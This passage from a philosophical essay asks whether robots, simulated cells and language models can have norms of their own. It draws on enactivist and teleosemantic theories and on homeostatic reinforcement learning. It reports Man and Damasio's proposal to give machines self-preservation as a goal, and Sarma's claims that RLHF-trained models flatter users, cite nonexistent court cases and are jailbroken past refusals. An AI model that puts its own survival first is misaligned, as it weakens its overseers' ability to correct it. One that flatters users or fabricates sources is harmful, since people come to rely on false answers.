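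But the robots used the words only for labelling, so a wrong word could disrupt the game Steels and Vogt had set up but could not send a robot to the wrong place. Uexküll's son Thure described signs as instructions that tell an animal what to do, and by that standard the words had no meaning for the robots.

Another of Ziemke and Sharkey's examples is a robot that finds its way to the calling song of a male cricket. A female cricket does the same, and this leads to mating. Ziemke and Sharkey say that the cricket's behaviour contributes to its "life-task" and that the robot has no such task, so the robot's success is "entirely extrinsic" to it. In their view, training does not change this, because a designer starts the process and judges the result.

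They also argue more generally that nobody can add autonomy from outside to a system that lacks it. An organism begins as a living cell that is already autonomous, and it remains autonomous as it develops, whereas a robot begins as a collection of parts and a program.

This cannot be right as it stands, because the first cells arose from chemicals that were not autonomous. Ziemke and Sharkey could reply that those cells formed by themselves, without anyone putting anything into them. But if a chemist assembled a cell exactly like a natural one, they could deny it norms only because of its history, and then the present organisation they admire in organisms would not be enough for having norms.

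### Why a body is not enough

In *Dynamic Interactions in Artificial Environments*, Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas examine the main ways of building adaptive machines and ask what still comes from outside the machine. In classical AI, programmers supply both the symbols and the rules for manipulating them. In behaviour-based robots, simple modules interact with the world and with one another. Adaptive behaviour can emerge from these interactions, but engineers have programmed what each module contributes. Networks that settle into stable patterns can use them to classify their surroundings, but they can make only as many distinctions as they have patterns.

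In 2008, Arnellos and colleagues argued in *Emergence and Downward Causation in Contemporary Artificial Agents* that such agents could not be genuinely autonomous. They said the agents lacked "functional emergence", by which they meant the emergence of functions that serve the system itself. Some of these machines do have functional emergence in the sense used for Pask's ear, but they lack normative emergence. On the researchers' later account, the machines would need interaction closure, so that their actions helped to keep them going.

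Pask's cell is some evidence against the first half of this critique. Pask did not specify its range of possible sensors, so not everything that matters in an artificial system has to come from its designer. A similar objection applies to *Glamour muscles*, which argues that a machine's design settles which inputs are relevant and which actions are permissible, even if the machine can add and remove its own components. That describes most robots well, but Pask's cell and Layzell's circuits both came to depend on inputs that their designers had not selected. In both cases, the criterion of success still came from outside the system.

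In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) criticise embodied AI, which gives a machine a body and lets intelligent behaviour arise from a loop in which its movements change what it senses and its sensations change how it moves. They argue that such a loop does not make anything significant from the machine's own perspective. The floor robot already has one, because driving toward the lamp makes the light brighter. If its engineers reversed the connections so that it fled from the lamp, the loop would be just as closed, so the loop alone cannot make either direction better for the robot.

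They set two requirements for an artificial agent that would have a perspective of its own:

1. It must generate its own identity as a distinct system, at some level of description.
2. It must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the conditions for its own viability.

These correspond to autopoiesis and adaptivity. The phrase "at some level of description" allows for a system whose identity does not consist in metabolism.

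On this approach, an engineer can only create conditions in which a system with goals might arise, not write the goals into it. Those goals might have nothing to do with clean floors. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017) apply the same idea to programs that make art. The explanation of why such a program is being creative ultimately refers to its designer's values and goals. The paper uses the enactive requirements to look for conditions under which the explanation could refer to the program's own values and goals.

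### An answer built into the definitions

*Emergence of Autonomy in Contemporary Artificial Agents*, by Gonzalez and Pessoa, is a commentary on the 2008 article by Arnellos and colleagues. Gonzalez and Pessoa agree that today's artificial agents are not genuinely autonomous in the article's sense, but call this "a simple consequence of the definitions adopted". In their view, the ideas of functional emergence and meaning need more explanation before they can support the conclusion. They also challenge defenders of the theory to state the conditions under which it would be false.

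The charge has force, because if an autonomous agent is by definition one that maintains itself and produces its own norms, we can tell without any experiments that the floor robot is not autonomous. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo show that researchers who define autonomy by behaviour tend to play down the difference between robots and animals, while those who define it by how a system constitutes itself tend to treat the difference as absolute. The two groups can agree about everything a robot does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

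A definition can still pick out something important, as defining water by its chemistry did. To show that this one does, its defenders need to connect it to a claim that could turn out to be false. Arnellos and colleagues come close when they say that an agent without interaction closure cannot develop new functions to deal with unforeseen conditions. That claim sounds testable, and Pask's cell looks like a counterexample, since it developed a response to sound that nobody had built into it. Arnellos and colleagues could reply that this response was not a new function because it did not serve the cell's own maintenance. But if nothing counts as a new function unless the system already has interaction closure, the claim is again true by definition.

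A better test would specify the behaviour in advance without using the word "function". For example, the theory might predict that robots with an imposed goal will stop finding new ways of coping once their surroundings change beyond a certain point, while robots that have to maintain themselves will keep finding them. If the first group did just as well, defenders of the theory could still say that its members had no norms, but they would have to admit that having norms or lacking them did not explain the difference in adaptability.

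### Where a goal came from and whose it is now

Organisms don't choose their needs, such as a bacterium's need for sugar or a frog's need for food. If a standard belongs to a system only when the system selected it, organisms have no norms of their own either. This is a problem for the view that a machine's goals are not its own simply because they came from somewhere else. Dennett made a similar point by comparing people to the sleeper's robot.

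Domestic animals weaken the contrast a critic might draw between engineers, who have goals, and natural selection, which has none. Farmers who wanted dogs to herd sheep chose which dogs to breed, much as engineers choose which controllers to copy. Yet a collie that goes lame has a problem of its own, even if the farmer no longer keeps sheep. A breeder's intentions can therefore shape an animal's traits while the animal's successes and failures remain its own.

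Artificial evolution can also work without an explicit score. Bird and Layzell mention a proposal to let simulated organisms reproduce according to their energy levels, so that nobody assesses their performance. The programmer still decides how much energy each activity uses and how much each kind of food provides, whereas in nature physics and chemistry determine these amounts. But if simulated and natural organisms depend on energy in the same way, it is not obvious why the standard should belong to the organism in nature and to the programmer in the simulation.

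The critics can still point out that breeders started with animals that already had something at stake. The same is true of people who acquire goals from others. A girl may begin piano lessons only because her parents insist, but come to care about playing well. She practises after they have stopped asking and is annoyed by mistakes that they cannot hear. She could make her parents' goal her own because she already had interests and could be pleased or frustrated by how things went.

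Pursuing a goal after others have lost interest in it is not enough to make it a machine's own. The floor robot would keep driving to its charger if the company that made it went bankrupt, and a clock keeps ticking after its owner dies. Pask's cell was a little harder to change than a stored instruction, because a well-established network resisted a change in the current. But if Pask had begun to reward a response to magnetism instead of sound, new threads would gradually have replaced the old ones. Nothing in the cell would have made this a loss, except perhaps for the threads that dissolved.

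So the origin of a goal does not settle whose goal it is now, and the argument from design fails if it relies on origin alone. The critics must then base their case on what the machine is like now. Teleosemanticists look to history, but they cannot help the critics because they accept a history that engineers arranged.

### Bickhard on robots

Bickhard seems to have said different things about machines. In earlier work, he wrote that truth value emerges in autonomous agents, "natural or artificial". In 2017, he argued that robots with no stake in their own existence cannot be genuine social agents.

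In the later argument, Bickhard holds that even a very good simulation of social life would not be social life, although a computer that simulates the running of a program is also running that program. In his account, people jointly create social realities, which range from governments and friendships to the way two pedestrians pass each other on a pavement. A robot could learn to keep to the right as reliably as anyone, but if it has no stake in existing at all, it cannot have a stake in existing as a participant in such arrangements.

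These claims are compatible because one concerns truth value and the other concerns social agency. A frog can have indications that are true or false without belonging to a society. The earlier claim is also limited to autonomous agents. For Bickhard, an autonomous system is one that maintains itself far from equilibrium, and "artificial" only means that someone could in principle build one. Such a system would not have to be autopoietic. Allen and Bickhard criticise autopoiesis for emphasising self-creation and independence from the environment, which they think leaves it unable to explain development or cognition.

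Some tension remains, because the reason Bickhard gives in 2017 implies more than he concludes. He also bases the normativity of indications on self-maintenance, so a robot without a stake would lack truth norms as well as social ones. Yet by the definition of C(a, o), the floor robot's indication is false in the room with the mirror. Bickhard could call it false without calling it an error for the robot, but that would separate truth value from the norms that are supposed to explain it. His earlier claim is safer if applied to machines that might one day exist than to the robots we have.

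Bickhard's remarks in interviews support this reading. Emerj reports his view that robots, as currently conceived, are too close to equilibrium to be thinking machines. In Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, he compares ordinary robots to rocks because all their parts are stable when left alone. But he notes that robots have become too complicated to design completely, so they have to learn their way around as infants do. He suggests that a robot could begin to have a stake in the world by maintaining what it has learned and what it has become through learning.

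The robot would then be maintaining an organisation it had acquired, rather than its metal parts. In most robots, this organisation consists of numbers in a memory chip, which are as stable as a rock. Pask's threads were closer to what Bickhard has in mind, because they held what the cell had learned and began to dissolve when the current stopped.

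## Whether a machine must maintain itself to have norms

If Pask's threads had a standard of their own, it was because they dissolved without the current they helped to carry. Barandiaran and Egbert tried to work out how such a standard could arise, using a simulated cell so simple that one equation describes its metabolism. They drew on the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who in 1952 described an animal's survival as staying inside a region in a space of "essential variables", such as body temperature and food level.

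In some later models of this kind, the modeller set the edge of the region by hand and studied behaviour that kept an agent inside it. In others, the edge followed from a simulated metabolism, but the models didn't include behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to model a cell whose metabolism determined the edge and whose behaviour could go right or wrong in relation to it.

### A cell with two chemicals

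The model has a food chemical, F, and a chemical A that stands for everything in the cell's metabolism. A helps to turn food into more A, and it also decays:

2A + F ⇌ 3A

A → waste

If A and F also stand for the concentrations of the two chemicals, A changes at the rate

dA/dt = −k_b A³/6 + k_f F A²/2 − k_d A.

The first term covers A turning back into food, the second covers the production of new A, and the third covers decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b to 0.45 and the other two constants to 1.

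When F stays at 1.4, the cell can settle in only two states. Either A reaches 7.57 and stays there, or it falls to zero and the cell is dead. The tipping point between them is at about 1.76. Above it the cell makes A faster than it loses it, until A reaches 7.57, and below it decay wins. If there is too little food, the cell dies however much A it starts with. The living state exists only if

F ≥ (2/k_f) √(2k_b k_d/3) ≈ 1.095.

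A cell is in the viable region if it would stay alive with the food supply it has now. In the precarious region, it is still alive but will die unless the food supply improves. In the terminal region below that, no improvement could save it in time, for example because the membrane lets food in too slowly.

The figure 1.76 follows from the rates at which A forms and decays. Nobody typed it into the program, whereas a thermostat switches on at 20 degrees because someone set the dial to 20.

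### The normative field

For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate how steeply food would have to rise, at a steady rate, to bring the cell back to viability in time, and they call the resulting map the normative field. A cell with little food but plenty of A has time to spare, so it needs only a slow rise, while a cell short of both needs a steep one. The field therefore treats failure as a matter of degree, which a line between life and death cannot do.

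The following example uses the paper's equation and constants, but its other figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. It also replaces the steady rise in food with a single jump, which is easier to calculate. With these constants, A holds steady when F = 2/A + 0.15A. Suppose three cells are in water where F is 1, so all three are dying.

| A now | Rate of change of A | Lowest F that would save the cell | Jump needed |
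|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.8 | about 1.1 | about 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −0.575 | 2.15 | 1.15 |

The cell with the most A is losing it fastest, but it is the easiest to save. Ranking the cells only by how quickly they are declining would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Barandiaran and Egbert define normative action as behaviour whose effect correlates positively with the normative field. If the middle cell swims to where F is 1.4, it acts as the norm requires and survives. If it stops where F is 1.2, it has moved in the right direction but not far enough, and it dies. If it swims to where F is 0.8, it has acted against the norm. In the viable region the field is zero because the cell doesn't have to do anything.

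### Swimming for food

To study behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert put the cell in a two-dimensional world where food was most concentrated at the centre and decreased with distance. Like the bacterium *E. coli*, the cell swam straight while food seemed to be increasing and otherwise tumbled to face a random direction. They added random error to its measurement of food, so it sometimes tumbled when it should have kept going.

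Barandiaran and Egbert show three typical runs from different starting distances. One cell began in the precarious region, moved toward viability, swam the wrong way for a while, recovered, left the viable region again and finally returned to stay. They call its two wrong turns mistakes. Another cell drifted slightly down the gradient at first. By the time it was swimming the right way, as its norm required, A had fallen to about 2, and the cell died still swimming that way.

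In a simplified version without randomness, the cell always heads for the peak. If x is its distance from the peak, then F = 2e^(−x²) and dx/dt = −0.1x. This cell survives from many starting points where a cell with a fixed food supply would die. Barandiaran and Egbert call these points the adaptive region. The rest of the precarious region is futile, since a cell there can follow its norm perfectly and still die. The third cell in the table would be in the futile region, because it needs an F of 2.15 and F never exceeds 2 in this world.

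Barandiaran and Egbert admit that their cell follows its norms "blindly". It responds to food regardless of how much A it has, so its metabolism does not affect where it swims. They suggest making the swimming depend on A as well, and note that many species of bacteria adjust their movement to their metabolic state.

They also say that norms have no causal effect of their own. The normative field consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and such facts do not act on the cell. This weakens Bickhard's objection that Millikan's historical functions make no causal difference, because on this account norms based on present organisation make none either. The two views still differ, because an exact duplicate of the cell would have the same normative field from the moment it appeared.

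### Following a stand-in

The simulated cell can ignore its normative field because, in its world, more food is always better. Real organisms also rely on stand-ins for what affects their survival. People can feel cold and hunger but not a lethal dose of radiation, although the norm of avoiding it applies to them just as much. An organism that had to measure everything relevant to its survival could hardly get started, so it makes sense that simple organisms follow a few gradients that usually lead to better conditions.

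Even nonliving things can easily follow a gradient. Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and apply a high voltage. The beads link up into a branching tree that repairs itself when broken, squeezes around obstacles and sweeps across the oil collecting charge. The tree tends to move into arrangements that dissipate the electrical energy faster, which also happens to keep it together. But this depends on the voltage, the oil and the size of the dish, which the experimenters control and the tree cannot affect.

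The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a hypothetical molecular system, the autogen, that has more control over its own conditions. Several catalysts help produce one another and also produce molecules that assemble into a shell, which stops the catalysts from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the catalysts start making shell molecules again until a new shell closes around them. Without each other, the reactions would use up their ingredients and the shell would finish growing, but each process stops the other from running to its end.

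Unlike the tree of beads, the autogen produces the constraints that its persistence depends on. But its basic design only lets it rebuild itself, not look for better surroundings. A system that combined the two would follow a gradient because of how it was organised, and following the gradient would maintain that organisation. That is a reasonable minimum for saying that a system uses a stand-in to follow a norm of its own.

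The floor robot also follows a stand-in, since it lacks charge but steers by brightness. Its engineers linked the two, and the mirror broke that link by reflecting light without supplying charge. A sugar substitute breaks the bacterium's link in the same way. Stand-ins therefore make error possible, but only functional error.

### Robots that relearn to see

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, Di Paolo applied Ashby's ideas to the inside of a controller. He simulated robots that steer toward lights using a small network of artificial neurons. Each neuron has a range of normal activity. If its activity leaves that range, its connections change until the activity returns. Di Paolo evolved the robots both to approach a long series of lights and to keep their neurons within range.

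He then swapped the robots' left and right sensors. At first they could no longer approach the lights. In most cases the neurons also left their normal range, so their connections began to change, and after a long period of failure the robots could find lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

The previous section proposed a test of whether only self-maintaining systems keep finding new ways to cope when their surroundings change. Di Paolo's robots are some evidence against that idea. They coped with a disruption that was not part of the task they had evolved to do, yet they did not maintain themselves in the enactivist sense, since a simulated neuron does not die when its activity leaves its range. *Need is All You Need* (2022), a paper on homeostatic neural networks, says that homeostatic features in such earlier work came "from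 the outside-in".

The recovery also depended on the selection procedure Di Paolo used to evolve the networks, which had linked steady neurons to finding lights. The neurons' standard is separate from the robot's task, so a network could in principle become steady while the robot drove in circles, with no internal sign of a problem.

### Reward as the relief of a need

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the designer normally decides what earns reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate reward from the state of the agent's body instead. Let h₁ to h_N be quantities such as blood sugar and temperature, and let h₁* to h_N* be their set points, the levels that are ideal for the animal. The animal's drive is its distance from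 the ideal,

D(H) = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where H is the whole internal state, and n and m determine how steeply drive rises. If an outcome changes the state by K, its reward is the drop in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

For example, with a single quantity, n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the shortfall or surplus. A meal worth 4 units then gives a reward of 100 − 36 = 64 to an animal that is 10 units short, but only 36 − 4 = 32 to one that is 6 units short. The same meal is a punishment for an animal already at its set point, because its reward is 0 − 16 = −16.

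Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its total deviation from the set point, if it gives less weight to future rewards than to present ones. Without this discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A path that took the agent close to starvation would then score as well as a comfortable one with the same endpoints.

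The theory explains some behaviour that looks wasteful. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but animals that received a signal before each daily injection gradually learned to resist the drop. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept their average deviation from normal temperature small.

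Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that animals estimate a food's effect from its taste and smell, because digestion is too slow to guide learning. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water that went straight into the stomach. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes as if it will relieve hunger but does not. Of the models discussed here, theirs comes closest to containing something that could be false, because the estimated effect and the real one are separate quantities. But the error is a false representation only if the estimate represents the effect on the body, and calling it an "estimate" does not establish that.

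### Who chose the set point?

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) presents the approach as a way for robots to learn to satisfy several needs without a reward system outside their bodies. In simulations, agents had to move to get food, and they learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states, without the designer having to reward each step.

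But someone still has to supply the set point and the formula for drive. Keramati and Gutkin treat both as products of evolution in animals, but chose them themselves for their simulations. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning methods, gives a formula that penalises any departure from an ideal level. It contrasts this with reducing only shortfalls, since an animal that has eaten well does not normally try to get back to the edge of hunger. Suppose a robot's set point is 80 per cent charge and its battery is full. Under the first rule it should run the battery down to 80 per cent, and under the second it has nothing to correct. The battery is the same in both cases, so it does not alone determine which rule is right.

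*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which applies homeostatic learning to agents that can sense each other's internal states, claims that set points are not arbitrary because the agent's viability depends on them. That is true of body temperature in mammals. For a simulated agent, it depends on what happens when the agent strays from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin ran 100,000 simulated agents that started 30 units from their set point, and none ever strayed more than 61 units from it. They take this to show how animals could avoid fatal states without having to experience them. But no state in this simulation was fatal, and an agent 61 units from its set point was unimpaired apart from having a large deviation to reduce.

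*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* goes further by defining an agent as vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that the worse its condition gets, the harder it is for the agent to maintain itself. Hunger weakens an animal, for example, and a weak animal finds less food. Designers can build this loop into an agent, and then straying from the set point makes the agent less able to return to it, in addition to triggering the penalty they wrote into the formula.

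Some biologists think that organisms have no set points, only levels at which opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the balancing processes can be described by an energy function whose lowest point serves as the set point. But when F is 1.4, the protocell's energy function has two low points, at A = 7.57 and A = 0. The cell is dead at A = 0, so if every stable level is a set point, being dead is one of its set points. Jonas made much the same complaint about the cyberneticians' definition of purpose, which gave every machine the purpose of wearing out.

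An enactivist can answer that at A = 0 there is no longer a cell for which that state could be good. This reply is sensible but relies on the cell's organisation, not on the mathematics of stability. A set point alone, whether or not someone chose it, does not explain why reaching it is a success.

### Soft robots with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals they are. They propose that a machine should have self-preservation as an overarching goal of its own and should regulate its internal state as organisms do. They claim only that such a machine could, under certain conditions, have something like feelings, which in people reflect how well the body is doing.

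The machine would need a body that could be harmed and a way to sense the harm. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that an organism's feelings signal when something needs repair. Man and Damasio propose using soft robotics to build suitable bodies. Engineers have already made stretchable electronic skins that locate damage and circuits that heal after a cut. Man and Damasio expect that methods for combining information from several senses will help the machine relate its surroundings to the state of its body.

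A soft, fragile body would make damage affect the robot's behavior more, but it is less clear that the damage would matter to the robot. A sandcastle is fragile too, and adding a sensor that detected its collapse would not give it an interest in staying up. A soft robot would also keep its shape if left in a cupboard, so it can be fragile without being precarious, that is, without having to maintain itself to continue existing.

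Whether a robot with a goal of self-preservation has norms of its own depends on whether its efforts to protect itself help maintain whatever produces those efforts, regardless of who gave it the goal. A robot whose skin healed only because of the chemistry of the rubber would not qualify, but one that had to find and apply the material for its own repairs, and would lose the ability to do so if it failed, would come much closer.

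### When a simulated cell dies

Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell is a computer simulation, and when it dies, a number in the computer's memory falls to zero. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on whether a simulated metabolism establishes norms or only models them.

The first view has some merit. The computer is a physical thing, and the number in its memory really will fall to zero unless another number rises. If norms consist in facts about what would happen under different conditions, the running program has the same pattern of facts as a real cell. Enactivists also stress that an organism keeps its form while replacing its matter, so they cannot easily object that the form is now in silicon.

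Their better objection is that the simulation describes a process that maintains itself but isn't one, just as calculating that a bridge will fall doesn't make it fall. In a real cell that worked like the model, molecules of A would help to make new molecules of A, and if they disappeared, production would stop. In the computer, the value of A affects its next value, but the processor does the work by following the program, and neither depends on A. The processor runs just as well when A is zero, and the program remains intact for the next run.

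This argument does not depend on the modellers having chosen the constants, or on any special property of carbon. It would also exclude simulated organisms that reproduce according to their energy, if the computer runs just as well after they all die out. It would not exclude a program whose success kept its own computer running.

Real chemistry would not be enough by itself either. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a single reaction does not make an individual, so a flask of chemicals described by their equation would have a real tipping point but might still not have norms.

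### Is a low battery a need?

The floor robot is a physical machine, not a simulation, and its battery really does run down. Its engineers chose the charge level at which it starts to look for the lamp, say 20 per cent, and they could easily change it. The level at which the wheels stop turning depends instead on the motors and the battery, just as the protocell's tipping point depends on its reaction rates. A robot that waited until 1 per cent might never reach the charger, even if its engineers had chosen that level.

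A floor robot requires a certain amount of charge to keep moving, however anyone interprets the robot. A car requires petrol in the same sense, but the word "need" usually implies more than this. Recharging the battery restores everything the robot lost when it stopped, whereas food cannot revive an animal that has starved to death.

Many rechargeable batteries suffer lasting damage if they run too low, which makes them harder to keep charged afterwards. That gives the robot some vulnerability in the sense of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Engineers could go further and keep its controller only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. A flat battery would then erase everything the robot had learned about the house, including how to find the charger. The controller would therefore preserve itself by guiding the robot to the charger.

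This robot meets much of the organisational account of functions. Its charging behaviour helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the behaviour, and its parts make different contributions. But it does not make or repair its wheels, motors or chips. Organisational theorists could say, as they can of a panic attack, that the loop does not maintain what it depends on. But animals do not make the oxygen or sunlight they depend on either, so the theorists cannot demand that a system maintain everything it depends on. They would have to say how much of itself it must maintain.

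A defender of the robot could therefore say that it has a modest need for charge, because the charge preserves what it has learned. This case is stronger than the one for the original robot, although the only change is the kind of memory.

### Precarious matter or the right organisation

Even if a machine with norms must be made of something that decays, as cells do, decay is not enough to give it norms. The working memory in most computers stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so a circuit has to keep reading and rewriting the bits. A shopping list stored there would disappear without this activity, but it has no norms, because it does nothing to keep the circuit going.

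Decay thus matters only when the thing that would decay also works to prevent it. That description doesn't mention proteins or membranes. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that an autonomous agent need not be biologically alive, and that an artificial one would be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism. As part of her argument, she holds that a person who uses a device to think, such as a computer program for a difficult task, can form a single agent with it. This combined agent sets its own boundaries and pursues its own ends, but is not itself alive.

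As Tomczyk acknowledges, the combination meets these conditions because of the living person. Her example shows that an agent need not be alive as a whole, but it leaves open whether an agent could have no living parts. It also raises the question of where to draw the agent's boundary. A company repairs a robot, and the robot earns the money that pays for the repairs, so each keeps the other going. If they form a single system, a flat battery may be a failure by that system's standard, but the company's staff do most of the maintenance.

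Material still matters in practice. Cells, and to a lesser extent Pask's threads, are made of material that grows and dissolves as they work, whereas metal and silicon parts do not and need a factory to replace them. Self-maintenance is therefore easier to imagine in a dish of chemicals than in a vacuum cleaner. This makes the engineering harder, but it gives no reason to think that the right organisation in other materials would be insufficient for norms.

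Even a robot that succeeded in maintaining itself might have functional norms without truth norms. If the robot with the erasable controller drove into the mirror and its battery went flat, it would lose what it had learned, but that loss would not show that it had represented the charger as straight ahead. On Millikan's account, a suitable history of selection could make its state false even if it had nothing to lose.

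## Whether training gives today's AI systems norms of their own

Giving a wrong answer does not harm a language model. Its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it does, stay the same, and the computer keeps running. Likewise, the original floor robot could spend a year in a cupboard without harm. But the model has a long history of training, which kept some internal states because they worked better than others. Philosophers who derive norms from history can therefore say that the model has norms, while those who look to present organisation will deny that it has them.

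In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe training in stages. The model's weights start out random. Engineers feed in the beginning of a sentence, such as "Elephants don't play", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At first, "purple" may get the highest probability. An algorithm compares the result with the actual next word, "chess", and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this a vast number of times is called pre-training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. In some newer methods, another model trained to recognise good reasoning does the rating. When training ends, the weights stay fixed until someone resumes training.

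### Two questions about a learner

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask two questions about AI systems. Can the system evaluate its own behaviour? And do the criteria of success come from the system or from outside? Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and the paper argues that AI researchers should take more from enactivism. It gives these verdicts:

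| Approach | Does the system evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No, it needs labels that people supply | The people who label the data |
| Language models | No, they need external signals | The human text they imitate |
| Symbolic planning | Only by checking, usually yes or no, whether it has met a fixed goal | Whoever specifies the goal |
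| Feedback control | Yes, at each moment, by distance from a target | Whoever sets the target |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, over whole courses of action | Whoever writes the reward function |
| Intrinsic motivation | Yes, by internal signals such as learning progress | Partly the agent, but not its own organisation |

The difference between control and reinforcement learning shows up when a sofa stands between the floor robot and its lamp. A controller that only reduces the distance to the lamp drives up to the sofa and stays there. A reinforcement learner adds up the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on that follow from what it does, giving less weight to later ones:

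G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, each step toward the lamp earns 1 point, and recharging earns 10. Two steps up to the sofa are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A detour that earns nothing for three steps and then reaches the charger is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot learns to take the detour.

A reward function resembles a norm because it ranks some behaviour above other behaviour, but it contains no line between success and failure. If engineers added 5 points to the reward for every step, in runs of equal length, all the totals would rise by the same amount and the same behaviour would still be best. A robot's score could go from negative to positive without any change in what the robot did. Someone who counts a score below zero as a failure is therefore using a standard that the reward function doesn't contain.

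A trained robot also usually runs without its reward function, which engineers need only while adjusting the weights. On Shea's account, this does not matter, because the feedback that shaped the robot's behaviour has already given it functions. An organisational theorist will say that a standard cannot be the robot's own if it no longer plays any part in how the robot works.

Intrinsic motivation comes closest to satisfying Rafiee and Sutton's second question. For example, a robot might receive a reward equal to the drop in its prediction error. If its error in predicting what happens in the kitchen falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it receives 0.2. Once it has mastered the kitchen, it receives nothing more there. It also receives nothing for watching television static, because its predictions of static never improve. What is worth doing therefore depends on what this particular robot has learned so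 far, though somebody still chose the reward formula.

Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no current method achieves full autonomy, in which the criteria arise from the agent's own organisation. Their second question conflates where a criterion came from with whose it is now. As the case of domestic animals suggested, a criterion's origin does not settle whose it is now. That is the better question, and their reference to organisation points to it. But they leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, suggesting that it might involve maintaining battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. The last of these is close to Bickhard's suggestion that a robot could have a stake in maintaining what it has learned. A reward for learning progress does not provide that stake, since the robot earns the reward by gaining competence and loses nothing when it forgets.

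### Can an optimiser obey a norm?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, concludes more harshly that systems built by optimisation cannot be governed by norms at all, however capable they become. On Sarma's account, a system is governed by norms only if it treats some actions as forbidden, rather than as things that lower its score, and stops when it is about to do one of them. It is not enough for a standard to apply to the system. For example, when an aircraft's instruments contradict one another, the autopilot keeps calculating the best course from bad readings, while a human pilot stops, and does so for a reason other than getting a higher score.

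Sarma derives two requirements. "Incommensurability" means that the system never trades certain boundaries against other values. "Apophatic responsiveness" means that when something threatens one of these boundaries, an alarm halts processing rather than adjusting it. The alarm has to respond to the boundary itself, not to expected reward. Sarma argues that the alarm cannot work by reasoning and must be more like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, because the reasoning may be what has gone wrong. If a second monitor checked the alarm's reasoning, that monitor would need a third to check it, and so on without end.

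Sarma argues that RLHF violates both requirements. Training needs a single number to maximise, so accuracy and user satisfaction are scored on the same scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points and the system can gain 101 points of satisfaction by giving it up, it will do so. And because the system always produces a high-scoring output, it never simply halts. Sarma thinks this explains why language models agree with users' false statements and cite court cases that do not exist.

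The argument is weakest where it infers how a system works from how engineers trained it. It applies only where maximising an objective determines every change of state. That describes the algorithm that adjusts the weights, but a finished language model calculates probabilities for the next token without using a reward. Sarma relies on a similar distinction to explain why evolution does not rule out norms in people. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but the brains it produced are "adaptation-executors" that follow their own logic. Natural selection also produced the hot-stove reflex. If selection for a single quantity could produce a real interrupt in people, training on a single quantity might produce one in a machine.

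Sarma could reply that what training actually produces is not a real interrupt, because people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past a model's refusals. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities seems to support this. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j),

which is never exactly zero, so the formula rules nothing out. But many systems then discard all but the highest-scoring tokens, which does rule out the rest. People also give way under pressure. Sarma says that they have failed to use a capacity they possess, whereas a model that gives way never had it. Since the behaviour is the same in both cases, it cannot be the evidence for this difference.

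The regress of monitors does not help either. A reflex can fail too, and nothing checks it. If an unchecked reflex can end the regress, it is unclear why unchecked reasoning could not.

Sarma leaves open whether a system could meet the requirements by combining an optimiser with other components. Many AI agents already have this form, since the program that runs the model can block certain commands whatever the model outputs. Sarma classes this kind of safety filter as external management, like a guard standing over a worker. Whether that is right depends on whether the agent is the model alone or also includes the program.

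Even a sound version of the argument would rule out only norms that a system recognises and refuses to break. Hearts and sensory systems don't recognise norms, yet hearts can malfunction and, on many accounts, sensory systems can misrepresent. A language model could likewise be subject to functional and truth norms without recognising them.

### What a rater's approval selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have states that are correct or incorrect about the world, though they do not claim that these models understand anything or have minds. They ask whether a model's vectors, the lists of numbers it computes with, are about anything apart from what people read into them. The final version (2026) takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about some feature of the world, and a history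 of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

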